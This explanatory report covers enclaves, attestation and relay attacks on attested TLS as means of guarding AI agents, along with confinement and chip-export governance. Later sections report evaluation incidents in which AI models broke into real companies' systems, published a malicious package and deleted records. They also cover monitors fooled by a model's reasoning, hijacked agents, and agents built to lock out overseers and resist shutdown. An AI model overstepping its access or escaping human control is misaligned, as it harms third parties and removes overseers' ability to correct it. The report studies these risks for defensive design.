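The bank also needs to know which hash to expect. The industry has struggled with this since the 2000s, when manufacturers began putting Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) into millions of laptops. These small security chips record what software a computer starts. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, TPMs never had the broad effect their designers hoped for because nobody built a system for distributing and maintaining the correct values. Enclaves have the same problem. In a 2025 IDC survey cited by the blog, 84% of IT leaders named validating attestation as their top challenge. A standard format for publishing expected values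 had matured by December 2025, but few vendors were using it.

A guardrail's developer can solve part of the problem with a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same program. Ordinary builds often differ because compilers insert dates, file paths or other details of the machine they run on. Once the developer has removed these differences, the bank can compute the expected hash itself.

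A transparency log addresses a different risk, that the developer quietly gives one customer a special version. The log is a public record that the developer can add to but can't delete from unnoticed. Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests from its devices. Unmitigated Risk explains that Apple publishes every production build in the log, that users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log, and that researchers can test the software in a virtual environment. An agent developer that did the same could still publish a harmful guardrail, but doing so would leave permanent evidence.

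Somebody then has to read the code. A matching hash shows that the running program came from the published source, even if nobody outside the company has read that source. The spending rules are only a tiny part of the code that the bank trusts. If the developer releases a new version every week, the review has to start again each time.

In practice, most banks would rely on somebody else's review. Ethereum IPTF's guide to enclaves for institutions includes a registry of approved measurements, so that verifiers can recognize a correct one. Whoever runs the registry can approve a bad program or leave an old one on the list. The verifier's own software can fail too. In August 2026 Edgeless Systems disclosed a critical flaw in its confidential computing product, Contrast. The policies that Contrast generates to specify which software may run did not detect every substituted software image.

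### A genuine enclave, but the wrong connection

A valid report with the right hash can also come from a machine other than the one at the other end of the connection. Websites normally prove their identity through TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, by presenting a certificate for their name. Attested TLS adds remote attestation to this protocol, often by sending the evidence during the handshake, when the two sides agree on encryption keys.

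Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has led a series of studies of these designs. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed Intel's RA-TLS and TLS-a, a draft internet standard. Both replaced the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, so a client could check what software the server was running but not whose server it was. An attacker could therefore divert the connection to another machine running the same software, and every check would still succeed.

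Diversion would be a particular problem for a design like *Proof-of-Guardrail*, which leaves the developer's private agent out of the measurement. If such a service used one of these protocols without a separate check on the server's identity, a diverted customer could be connected to a different developer's agent behind the same public guardrail.

A second study, by Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, examined relay attacks, in which the client verifies a genuine enclave but encrypts its data for an attacker's machine. To prevent this, designers add a value to the attestation evidence that is meant to bind the evidence to the current connection. The team tested seven ways of doing this with ProVerif, a tool for analysing security protocols. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists them.

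| Method | Value that binds the evidence to the connection |
|---|---|
| 1 | A random number from the client's TLS message |
| 2 | A random number the client sends for attestation |
| 3 | A value derived from the handshake at an early stage |
| 4 | The server's public key |
| 5 | Methods 2 and 3 together |
| 6 | Methods 2 and 4 together |
| 7 | Methods 2, 3 and 4 together |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks. The researchers attribute this to the binding value, which doesn't include a secret shared by the client and the enclave. They conclude that evidence sent during the handshake may be unable to strongly protect the data that follows, whichever value designers choose.

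The practical risk depends on what the attacker can obtain. *Intra-handshake.fail* (Sardar, 2026) shows that if the evidence contains only the client's random number, an attacker can pass that number on to a genuine enclave. If the evidence contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which is supposed to stay in the enclave. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, getting that key requires physical access or an advanced attack through the processor. Sardar and colleagues consider this too narrow, because a bug in the enclave's software or a poor source of random numbers could also expose the key. They point to a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 chips return insufficiently random values, but do not claim that it exposed a key in any of these products.

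CVE-2026-33697, published in March 2026, concerns Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) recorded no exploitation at the time. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists three other affected systems: Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium. According to Sardar, Trail of Bits had extensively reviewed the security of Meta's system without finding the relay attacks. Expert review can therefore miss a protocol flaw that only formal analysis reveals.

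Some of the mistakes found on closer inspection were simpler. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept AMD evidence even when the field meant to bind that evidence to the connection was empty.

### How vendors and standards bodies responded

The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025 and informed the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, in January 2026. In July the consortium's developers archived their implementation, and the vulnerable TLS draft was withdrawn. Sardar and colleagues want developers to send the evidence after the handshake instead. By then the client and server share secret keys, and the enclave can bind its evidence to them. Privasys, another affected vendor, made this change in September. Sardar says the proposed standard for this approach is still being formally analyzed.

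Sardar and colleagues wrote in September that both Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) listed only older versions of Contrast as vulnerable, which suggests that 1.16.0 contains a fix. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that SEAT, the IETF group working on attested connections, is incorporating formal verification into its standards.

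Some vendors think the coverage exaggerated the problem. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the flaw lies in one way of binding attestation to a connection, not in the hardware's root of trust. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells a product that works differently, but the published results support this point. The researchers did not forge a manufacturer's signature. But even with a genuine signature, a patient's medical records could go to the wrong machine.

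*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another remedy. The server keeps its ordinary certificate, so the client can check whose server it is. The server also separately attests that the key for the current connection came from the protected machine.

The payment agent is less exposed than the hospital's agent because the bank checks the enclave's signature on every payment. An attacker who only relayed the enclave's report could not produce that signature. A hospital patient sends confidential text over the connection itself, so the connection has to end in the right enclave.

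### Could a government order a false report?

Intel, AMD, Nvidia and AWS are all American companies, so one government has legal power over most of the root certificates that a verifier is likely to use. An agent with a protected GPU can depend on several of these firms at once. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* tested TDX with an H100 on Google Cloud, using verification services run by Intel and Nvidia. A customer using this setup has to trust both manufacturers, as well as Google to keep intruders away from the hardware.

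A separate verification service helps only against the cloud provider. Unmitigated Risk observes that a provider that both runs an enclave and verifies the enclave's reports is vouching for itself, and that Intel's service avoids this. But Intel also made the processor, so its service doesn't protect against Intel itself.

Techzine's *Europe's sovereign cloud has a blind spot* argues that RISAA, a 2024 US surveillance law, requires chip makers such as Intel and AMD to give American intelligence agencies access. This reading is contestable. No such order to a chip maker has become public, and a chip maker required to help with surveillance would not necessarily have to sign false certificates.

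The US government has tried something similar, however. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, which would run the software only if Apple signed it. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone by other means, so the courts never settled whether they could compel a company to do this.

European officials already treat the dependence as a problem. Loohuis (2026), in *Europe built sovereign clouds to escape US control*, describes a French scheme that certifies cloud providers against nearly 1,200 technical requirements, and notes that nobody certifies the management processors inside Intel's and AMD's chips. AMD's management processor signs SEV-SNP reports. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security told The Register that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital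 sovereignty".

A false report from a manufacturer would be very hard to detect. If manufacturers had to publish every device certificate in a transparency log, an invented chip would leave a trace, but a copy of a real chip's key would not, because that chip's certificate would already be in the log. A European regulator checking an American company's agents can therefore treat a valid report as good evidence that the company has not cheated on its own, but the report is not good evidence against US government involvement. In the publicly known cases, researchers stole keys or exploited flaws, and none of these cases shows a manufacturer deliberately signing a false report.

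### Requiring two manufacturers

The bank could require signatures from two enclaves, one on an Intel processor and one on an AMD processor, before it pays. Each enclave would run the spending rules and sign the payment with its own key. A stolen Intel key would then not be enough to get a payment approved. Ethereum IPTF recommends spreading keys over several vendors and operators to limit the damage from any one of them.

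This is a good defence against a flaw in one company's chips, but it is weaker against flaws the chips share. TEE.fail exploited the same type of memory encryption on Intel and AMD machines. Both enclaves would also run the same guardrail, so a bug in its code would affect both, unless somebody paid for a second version written independently. Since Intel and AMD are both American, the scheme gives little protection against the US government. It might give more if one of the processors came from a manufacturer in another country, though the bank would then have to trust that manufacturer too.

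Requiring two signatures also makes the agent less reliable, because a fault in either enclave stops payments. The second enclave is another place where confidential data can leak, unless the developer splits the work so that neither enclave holds all the data.

Ethereum IPTF advises institutions not to rely on enclaves if they need protection from supply-chain compromise or from a state with physical access. For less demanding uses, it accepts enclaves on their own only for pilots and low-value operations. By that standard, an enclave with a $2,000 daily limit might be enough for the payment agent, but not for an agent that manages a pension fund.

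### Tying a machine to a known data centre

Since a standard report doesn't reveal where the machine is, several groups have proposed having somebody trustworthy vouch for its location or owner.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD chips only, and mainly for large clouds |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel chips only |
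| TEE Anchor | Any organisation the verifier trusts | Only as good as that organisation's physical security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Adds the TPM's own flaws and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud | Several independent organisations | Slow and costly registration, with a majority vote for each addition |

Intel's version is the closest to general use. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a specific machine belongs to a named owner. According to *Platform Ownership Endorsements* (Benny_Intel), Intel has released the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers these statements need.

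Sakurai, of the Japanese confidential computing company Acompany, proposes a similar scheme that covers Intel, AMD and Arm. A data centre's owner reads the unique identifier of each processor and signs a certificate for it. The bank checks the attestation report as usual and then confirms that the identifier in the report matches one in the owner's certificates. This extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. Sakurai tested the Arm version only in an emulator.

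The scheme works even if a developer has stolen an attestation key from a server in its own office. The manufacturer's certificate links that key to the office server's processor, which isn't on the data centre's list. The data centre can also withdraw its certificate for a machine as soon as it sells the machine or discovers tampering, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

These schemes would remove much of the advantage a dishonest developer gets from owning the server. They don't protect against an intruder inside the data centre or hardware altered before delivery, both of which Sakurai excludes. They also can't detect a manufacturer that forges reports, because the manufacturer could use the identifier of a processor on the list.

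The bank also has to choose whose certificates to accept. A developer that runs its own data centre could sign certificates for its own machines, which would prove nothing to the bank. When Google, Microsoft or Amazon runs agents in its own cloud, only a scheme with outside witnesses, such as Proof of Cloud, would add independent evidence. The certificate would have to include the type of rental, because a developer that rents a whole server usually controls the server's hypervisor.

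## When the agent itself is the adversary

A hardware enclave can work as its makers promised while the agent it protects sends a patient's records to the wrong person. This can happen even when the server is in a trusted data centre, its signatures are genuine, and its code has been reviewed.

### Keeping something in

An enclave protects its contents from outsiders, but a guardrail has to limit what the agent inside can do to the outside world. Lampson (1973) separated these two problems in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He observed that designers of protection systems mostly worried about unauthorised access, and asked what happens when a customer gives confidential data to a program that somebody else wrote. Even if the program can read only that data, it may secretly pass the data on to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem.

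He also mentioned that the service may not do what its owner advertised. He saw no general technical solution to that "short of program certification", but the customer can at least see the wrong results, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. The hospital's agent might cause either kind of harm, by leaking a diagnosis or by giving a patient bad advice. Because agents act on the world, evidence of bad work may come too late, for example after a payment has cleared.

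Lampson's rules for confinement show why agents are hard to confine. The strictest rule forbids a confined program to call any other program. He considered that impractical, and an agent that couldn't call tools would be of little use. A looser rule lets the program call others if each one is trusted or also confined. The hospital's agent breaks this rule when it looks up a medicine on a public website. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no information between calls, but agents keep notes from earlier conversations.

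Lampson's "masking" rule is closer to what a guardrail does. It requires the customer, not the confined program, to determine what goes out through each permitted channel. The payment agent nearly satisfies it, because it can send the bank only a payee from a list and an amount below the limit. An email to a patient is free text, which a guardrail can check but not determine. Lampson warned that programs also have unintended channels, such as their effect on a computer's load, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify them all. Where blocking a channel is too burdensome, he suggested limiting how much information it can carry.

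In Lampson's scheme, the supervisor, the software beneath all the other programs, enforces these rules, and the customer has to trust it. On a cloud server the hypervisor has this role, but a confidential virtual machine is designed so that the customer doesn't have to trust the hypervisor. Putting an agent in an enclave therefore removes the trusted supervisor that Lampson relied on for confinement. Confinement then has to come from software inside the enclave, a second enclave, or an outside service that can refuse the agent's requests.

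### Three arrangements

How much the hardware helps depends on where the agent runs in relation to its guardrail.

| Arrangement | What the hardware contributes | What depends on software and permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and guardrail in one enclave | Keeps the host away from both | Keeping the agent away from the guardrail's memory and keys |
| Agent and guardrail in separate enclaves | Also keeps the agent out of the guardrail's memory | Leaving the agent no route around the guardrail |
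| Agent administers the guardrail's host | Keeps the agent out of the guardrail, as it would any hostile host | Refusing actions that the guardrail hasn't approved, and keeping updates in other hands |

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* uses a single enclave, with only software between the agent and the guardrail. That software may be weak. Forough and colleagues cite an evaluation in which more than 75% of malicious shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) ran successfully on agents without runtime isolation. An enclave would not have lowered that figure, because the processor would have treated the commands as part of the protected workload. A single enclave may be enough for an agent that can only answer questions, but it is a poor choice for one that writes and runs code.

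If the agent and the guardrail run in separate enclaves, an agent that took complete control of its own enclave still could not read the guardrail's keys. It could only send requests to the guardrail, which it could do anyway. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a commercial version of this design, the key-management service Turnkey. A policy engine checks each of the agent's requests, and an isolated signer signs only those that meet the policy. The design still relies on the enclave's code being correct and on the agent having no other credentials.

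Running agents in separate enclaves doesn't help them decide whether to believe each other. Forough and colleagues point out that a single rogue agent can poison the reasoning of a whole group of collaborating agents. An attestation report can show the others what code sent a message, but not whether the message is true. TIVA, a payment framework described in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025), uses attestation to stop a modified agent from passing itself off as the legitimate one. Li and colleagues consider a different threat, the "hijacked authorized agent". This is the legitimate agent, running the approved code with valid credentials, but following instructions that an attacker planted in its data, so it passes every identity check.

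In the last arrangement, a company uses an agent to run its servers, including the one that hosts the guardrail. Enclaves suit this case better than one might expect, because AMD and Intel designed SEV-SNP and TDX to protect a program from whoever controls the hypervisor, and the protection is the same whether that is a person or an agent. But an agent that controls the hypervisor would also have the access that the software attacks on those designs require, though it couldn't fit an interposer by itself.

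An agent that controls the host can also switch the guardrail off, because enclaves don't guarantee availability. In the payment example this does no harm, since the bank rejects any payment without the enclave's signature. If the guardrail only watches the agent and raises alarms, switching it off removes the protection.

If the agent controls the host, it might also control the hypervisor, the firmware updates and the list of accepted hashes, and the attestation report would then give the company little protection from the agent. The company can avoid most of this risk by giving control of the host to somebody other than the agent, which ordinary permissions can easily enforce.

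None of the three arrangements improves the guardrail's judgement. When Llama Guard 3 misses an unsafe message, as it did for nearly half of those in Jin and colleagues' test, the enclave attests the mistaken approval just as it would a correct one. Strict rules can also miss attacks. Li and colleagues found that their rules detected 75% of attacks alone and 100% with a second layer that recognises known attack patterns.

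### What agents have done in practice

The most detailed public evidence about agents' conduct comes from cybersecurity tests that went wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. An outside partner had built the tests, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents comprised seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each, and the models lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

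In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies scanning new packages in sandboxes. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside systems and stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after it was unable to abort its task.

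Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it has given the independent evaluator METR wide access to investigate.

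The incidents provide no direct evidence about enclaves. The models attacked ordinary networked systems, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four. An enclave around the model would have changed nothing, because the open connection was a permitted route out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. That disclosure is more relevant to confinement, though test environments usually rely on software and network controls rather than enclaves.

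In two experiments, Anthropic researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. An instruction in a prompt can evidently become less effective within minutes. A spending limit in a separate program avoids this problem because the agent's reasoning doesn't affect the program's arithmetic.

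Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because they concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. If such a monitor had run in an enclave, a verifier could have confirmed that the intended program ran, but not that its conclusion was correct. A guardrail is safer if it judges the action itself, such as an upload to a public site, and gives little weight to the agent's explanation.

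### AI-found flaws and enclave software

Most of the attacks in earlier sections took experts months to develop, but AI systems are making that kind of work faster. When Anthropic described the results of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Intel's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* notes that these were mainly memory-safety errors, which account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft reports each year. TrustZone's secure applications are prone to the same errors.

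In at least one public case, an AI system has helped find flaws in enclave software. In 2025 Google researchers reviewed Intel's TDX module with Intel's help. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used Google's Gemini model to look for code that could leak secrets through transient execution. They gave Gemini 97 of the module's functions with the relevant specifications, and it analysed them in about five hours. It produced roughly 200 reports, nearly half of them duplicates, which the team took about three days to reduce to 16 genuine patterns. Intel had already fixed nine of these, and two were not exploitable on existing hardware. Intel acknowledged the other five as new weaknesses, which led to three CVE entries.

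The wider review also used manual reading and purpose-built tools. It found a flaw that let a hostile hypervisor fully compromise a protected machine. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports five vulnerabilities in all, plus 35 other weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. Intel had fixed the five by the time the report came out in February 2026, and Google found no sign that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

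People directed the work throughout. Gemini sometimes missed safety checks in the code or misidentified which memory was secret, and the team didn't ask it to build working attacks. But the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which couldn't process the whole module at once, and models have improved greatly since. Agents may now be able to do more than this 2025 result shows.

Later work suggests that human checking still matters. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) used agents to examine the firmware of small devices and found that the agents couldn't pinpoint flaws correctly unless people insisted on validation. One agent reported a weakness in Bluetooth encryption code that the device never activated. *Mjolnir* (2026) applies agents to the firmware and chip designs of roots of trust, the components that a device's other security checks depend on.

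Experts working with AI have already bypassed a hardware-backed protection, though not an enclave. *Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple’s Flagship Security Feature* (Witts, 2026) reports that a small team used the model to bypass Memory Integrity Enforcement in under a week. Apple had spent five years building this feature, which makes memory errors harder to exploit. There appears to be no public case of an agent exploiting an enclave flaw on its own initiative.

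The more immediate effect is on patching. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can turn vulnerabilities that are known but not yet widely patched into working attacks. Enclaves are particularly exposed because fixes often reach servers through slow BIOS updates, and many phones still accept old secure applications. A developer that wanted to cheat might need less expertise than RAND's attacker classes assume. Manufacturers can use the same models. Intel's *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing* says the company will scan drivers and firmware with Mythos Preview and do exploratory work on some hardware. That should eventually make the trusted software more secure, but until then a bank that relies on attestation will face more updates and more machines that are briefly out of date.

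### An agent that nobody can reach

An enclave that keeps out a hostile host also keeps out a well-meaning overseer. In 2024 the AI company Nous Research and Flashbots, a research group that works on Ethereum, used this property to build TEE_HEE, an agent that posted on the social network X and controlled an Ethereum wallet. Its creators wanted to prove that no person was secretly writing the posts.

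Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes handing an email account and an X account to a program running in an Intel TDX machine. The program changed both passwords to ones it generated and removed the other ways of getting into the accounts. It also created a wallet key inside the enclave. The machine then produced an attestation report containing the account's name, so outsiders could compare the report's measurement with the published code and see that nobody else had the password. The machine had no administrator login, and its owners could influence it only by stopping it.

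This setup uses the same mechanism as Proof-of-Guardrail for the opposite purpose, to prove that people have given up control. An overseer who disliked what TEE_HEE was doing could not have read its memory or corrected it. Switching the machine off would have stopped the posts but also destroyed any evidence that existed only in encrypted memory.

TEE_HEE's creators kept some control, since they could cut the power to the one machine that ran the agent. After seven days, the program would also print the account's credentials to a log so that they could recover the account. The agent's language model ran outside the enclave, through the routing service OpenRouter, so the agent also depended on that company.

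Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out how an agent might lose even these ties. They describe four levels of independence.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, with resources from a human sponsor | End the process or revoke its credentials |
| 2 | Pay its own costs | Shut down the machine it depends on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself elsewhere | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
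| 4 | Also adapt its methods and code | No single party can easily do it |

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue at least equals its operating cost, or E[*R*] ≥ *C*. The cost covers running the model, tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They cited a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, but that result dates from 2025 and is weak evidence about newer agents. They also noted that running costs were falling quickly, and that no comprehensive test yet compared what an agent earns with what it spends.

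Sources disagree about how close anyone has come to an agent that people can't stop. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites Spore.fun, an experiment with agents on blockchains secured by enclaves, as an example of agents that hold their own wallets and pay for their own computing "with no human able to reach in and stop them". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) is more sceptical of such claims. It argues that a wallet gives an agent neither intelligence nor the ability to run independently, since operators may still shut down the servers or the model.

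Sceptics are right that the owner of any single machine can always switch it off, but this is less reassuring when an agent can rent computers from many owners who have no reason to act together. An enclave also prevents the operator from retrieving the agent's passwords or wallet key, which would be a less drastic step than shutting the agent down. Money and accounts may therefore remain out of everyone's reach after the agent stops. Qu and colleagues mention an arrangement that avoids some of this, in which the agents share a wallet with their developer, who can halt them by withdrawing the funds.

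### Building oversight in

Overseers can keep their access if the developer includes it in the measured program before launch. TEE_HEE's seven-day recovery rule worked this way. Anyone could read the rule in the published code, and the creators couldn't quietly remove it or make it take effect sooner. A hospital could similarly require its agent's enclave to send a named safety officer a copy of every prompt and tool call, encrypted so that the cloud provider couldn't read it.

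Logs made in this way are stronger evidence than ordinary ones. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that, without attestation, a company can't verify that an agent's audit log reflects what actually ran rather than a later reconstruction. With attestation, investigators can check which program wrote the log. The guardrail has to write it, because a log written by the agent contains only the agent's account of events. The guardrail should also send entries promptly to an outside party, because the host can delete the log from its own disk or restore an older copy, even though it can't forge entries without breaking the enclave. *AI Identity* describes CrossGuard, which binds each agent's identity to its enclave and records the attestations on a blockchain, where no single host can erase them.

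Hiding keys from the agent also limits the damage if it is hijacked, because no planted text can make it reveal a key it doesn't have.

An enclave can also protect rules from the people who run the agent. On an ordinary server, an administrator can raise a spending limit with one command and change it back before anybody looks. The administrator might be dishonest or persuaded by the agent, or the agent might have obtained the administrator's login. In an enclave, changing the limit normally changes the program's hash, and the bank has to accept the new hash before it honours any payment from the program. This is probably the most valuable protection an enclave offers against an agent, because it holds even if the agent has persuaded somebody inside the company to help it. It fails if the developer lets operators change the limit through a settings file that the measurement doesn't cover.

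The same strictness can hamper an emergency response. If the hospital discovers that its agent is sending patients dangerous advice, staff can't tighten the address rule in the running enclave unless the program already allows it. The developer can include a stop command that the guardrail executes when two named people sign it. The host might fail to deliver the command, so the outside services also need a way to stop the agent. The mail provider can revoke the agent's key without access to the enclave, and the bank can do the same for a payment agent.

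## Compute governance: what it asks of chip hardware

A government has much less control over exported AI chips than a bank has over a payment agent, which the bank can stop at any time by rejecting its key. Once the buyer has the chips, it can resell them or use them to train a model the government would have forbidden. Compute governance tries to prevent this by controlling or monitoring the chips that AI development needs. Several proposals would build some of that control into the hardware, using secret keys and signed reports much as an enclave does.

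*Part II* of a three-part study (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives two reasons for starting with chips. Developers need very large numbers of them to train a leading model, and the supply chain is highly concentrated. Computing is also easy to count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulatory proposals often mention a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations) for a training run. One Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 800 years to reach that ceiling, so a developer would need thousands of them to pass it within a few months. Regulators would have to revise the ceiling regularly, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computing.

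Two American research organisations set out the main hardware options in January 2024. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* that many chips already had many of the necessary features, such as secure start-up, but that manufacturers would have to harden them before anyone relied on them against a determined opponent. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* described two ways to limit exported chips. Under a "fixed set", a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a particular group of chips, so a buyer couldn't combine many small purchases into a supercomputer. Under offline licensing, a chip would stop working unless it regularly received new permission. Since then, policymakers have paid most attention to the more modest idea of checking where the chips are.

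### Finding a chip by signal delay

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than light, and the signal has to go there and back. If *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, the distance *d* to the chip has an upper limit:

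*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.004 s / 2 = 600 km away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays can only make the chip seem further away than it is. An honest owner with a poor connection may therefore fail the check, but a smuggler can't pass it by tampering with the connection.

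The smuggler could pass the location check with a copy of the chip's key. An accomplice in Singapore could use the copy to sign the random number on an ordinary computer and reply in time, while the chip worked in Hong Kong. Without the copy, the accomplice would have to forward the number to the chip and wait for the answer, which would arrive too late. The check measures the distance to the key, so it locates the chip only if nobody can extract the key.

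Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. An unexplained delay of 0.2 milliseconds is enough to add 20 miles. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell Singapore from China, but the bank in the payment example needs to know whether a server is in a guarded data centre or in the developer's office across town. The bank would still need a certificate from the data centre.

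Researchers have demonstrated checks of this kind on H100s, and Nvidia has software that uses a similar method. Its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses server information and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export compliance programmes. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) explains that the company will require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the free tool. Nvidia gave no start date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring programme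 to qualify as official partners.

A cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has a good reason to install the location-reporting software, and a group of chips that suddenly stopped reporting would give investigators a lead. But a smuggler who buys through a front company won't install it. An operator who does install it controls the server it runs on, and how easily that operator could fake a location depends largely on whether the GPU itself signs the replies.

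### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes the committee's text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with methods available when the law takes effect.

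The bill requires little of the hardware, since a mechanism can be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure. The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism, and its options include signal-delay checks and periodic audits at the buyer's premises. The bill also bars the department from requiring kill switches, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely.

Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, rightly argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear sites, because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman also objects to the bill's deadlines, which are longer than in the May 2025 version, and suspects that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened them.

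Chip companies have opposed the bill. Nvidia's most prominent public argument has been that building kill switches and backdoors into chips would help hackers and hostile states, as its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025. This is a serious objection to any control that can switch a chip off, since anyone who stole the controlling key could shut down data centres around the world. The objection is much weaker against a location check, which only requires the chip to sign a number.

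Nvidia may also have been less worried about feasibility than the industry's opposition suggested. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking requirements in his bill were technically doable. The account helps Foster's case for the bill, but Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes it more plausible.

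Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment containing the chip security text with its one-year deadline. In July, Senator Banks's office said in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) that the Senate's version would include it along with two other bills on chip exports. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

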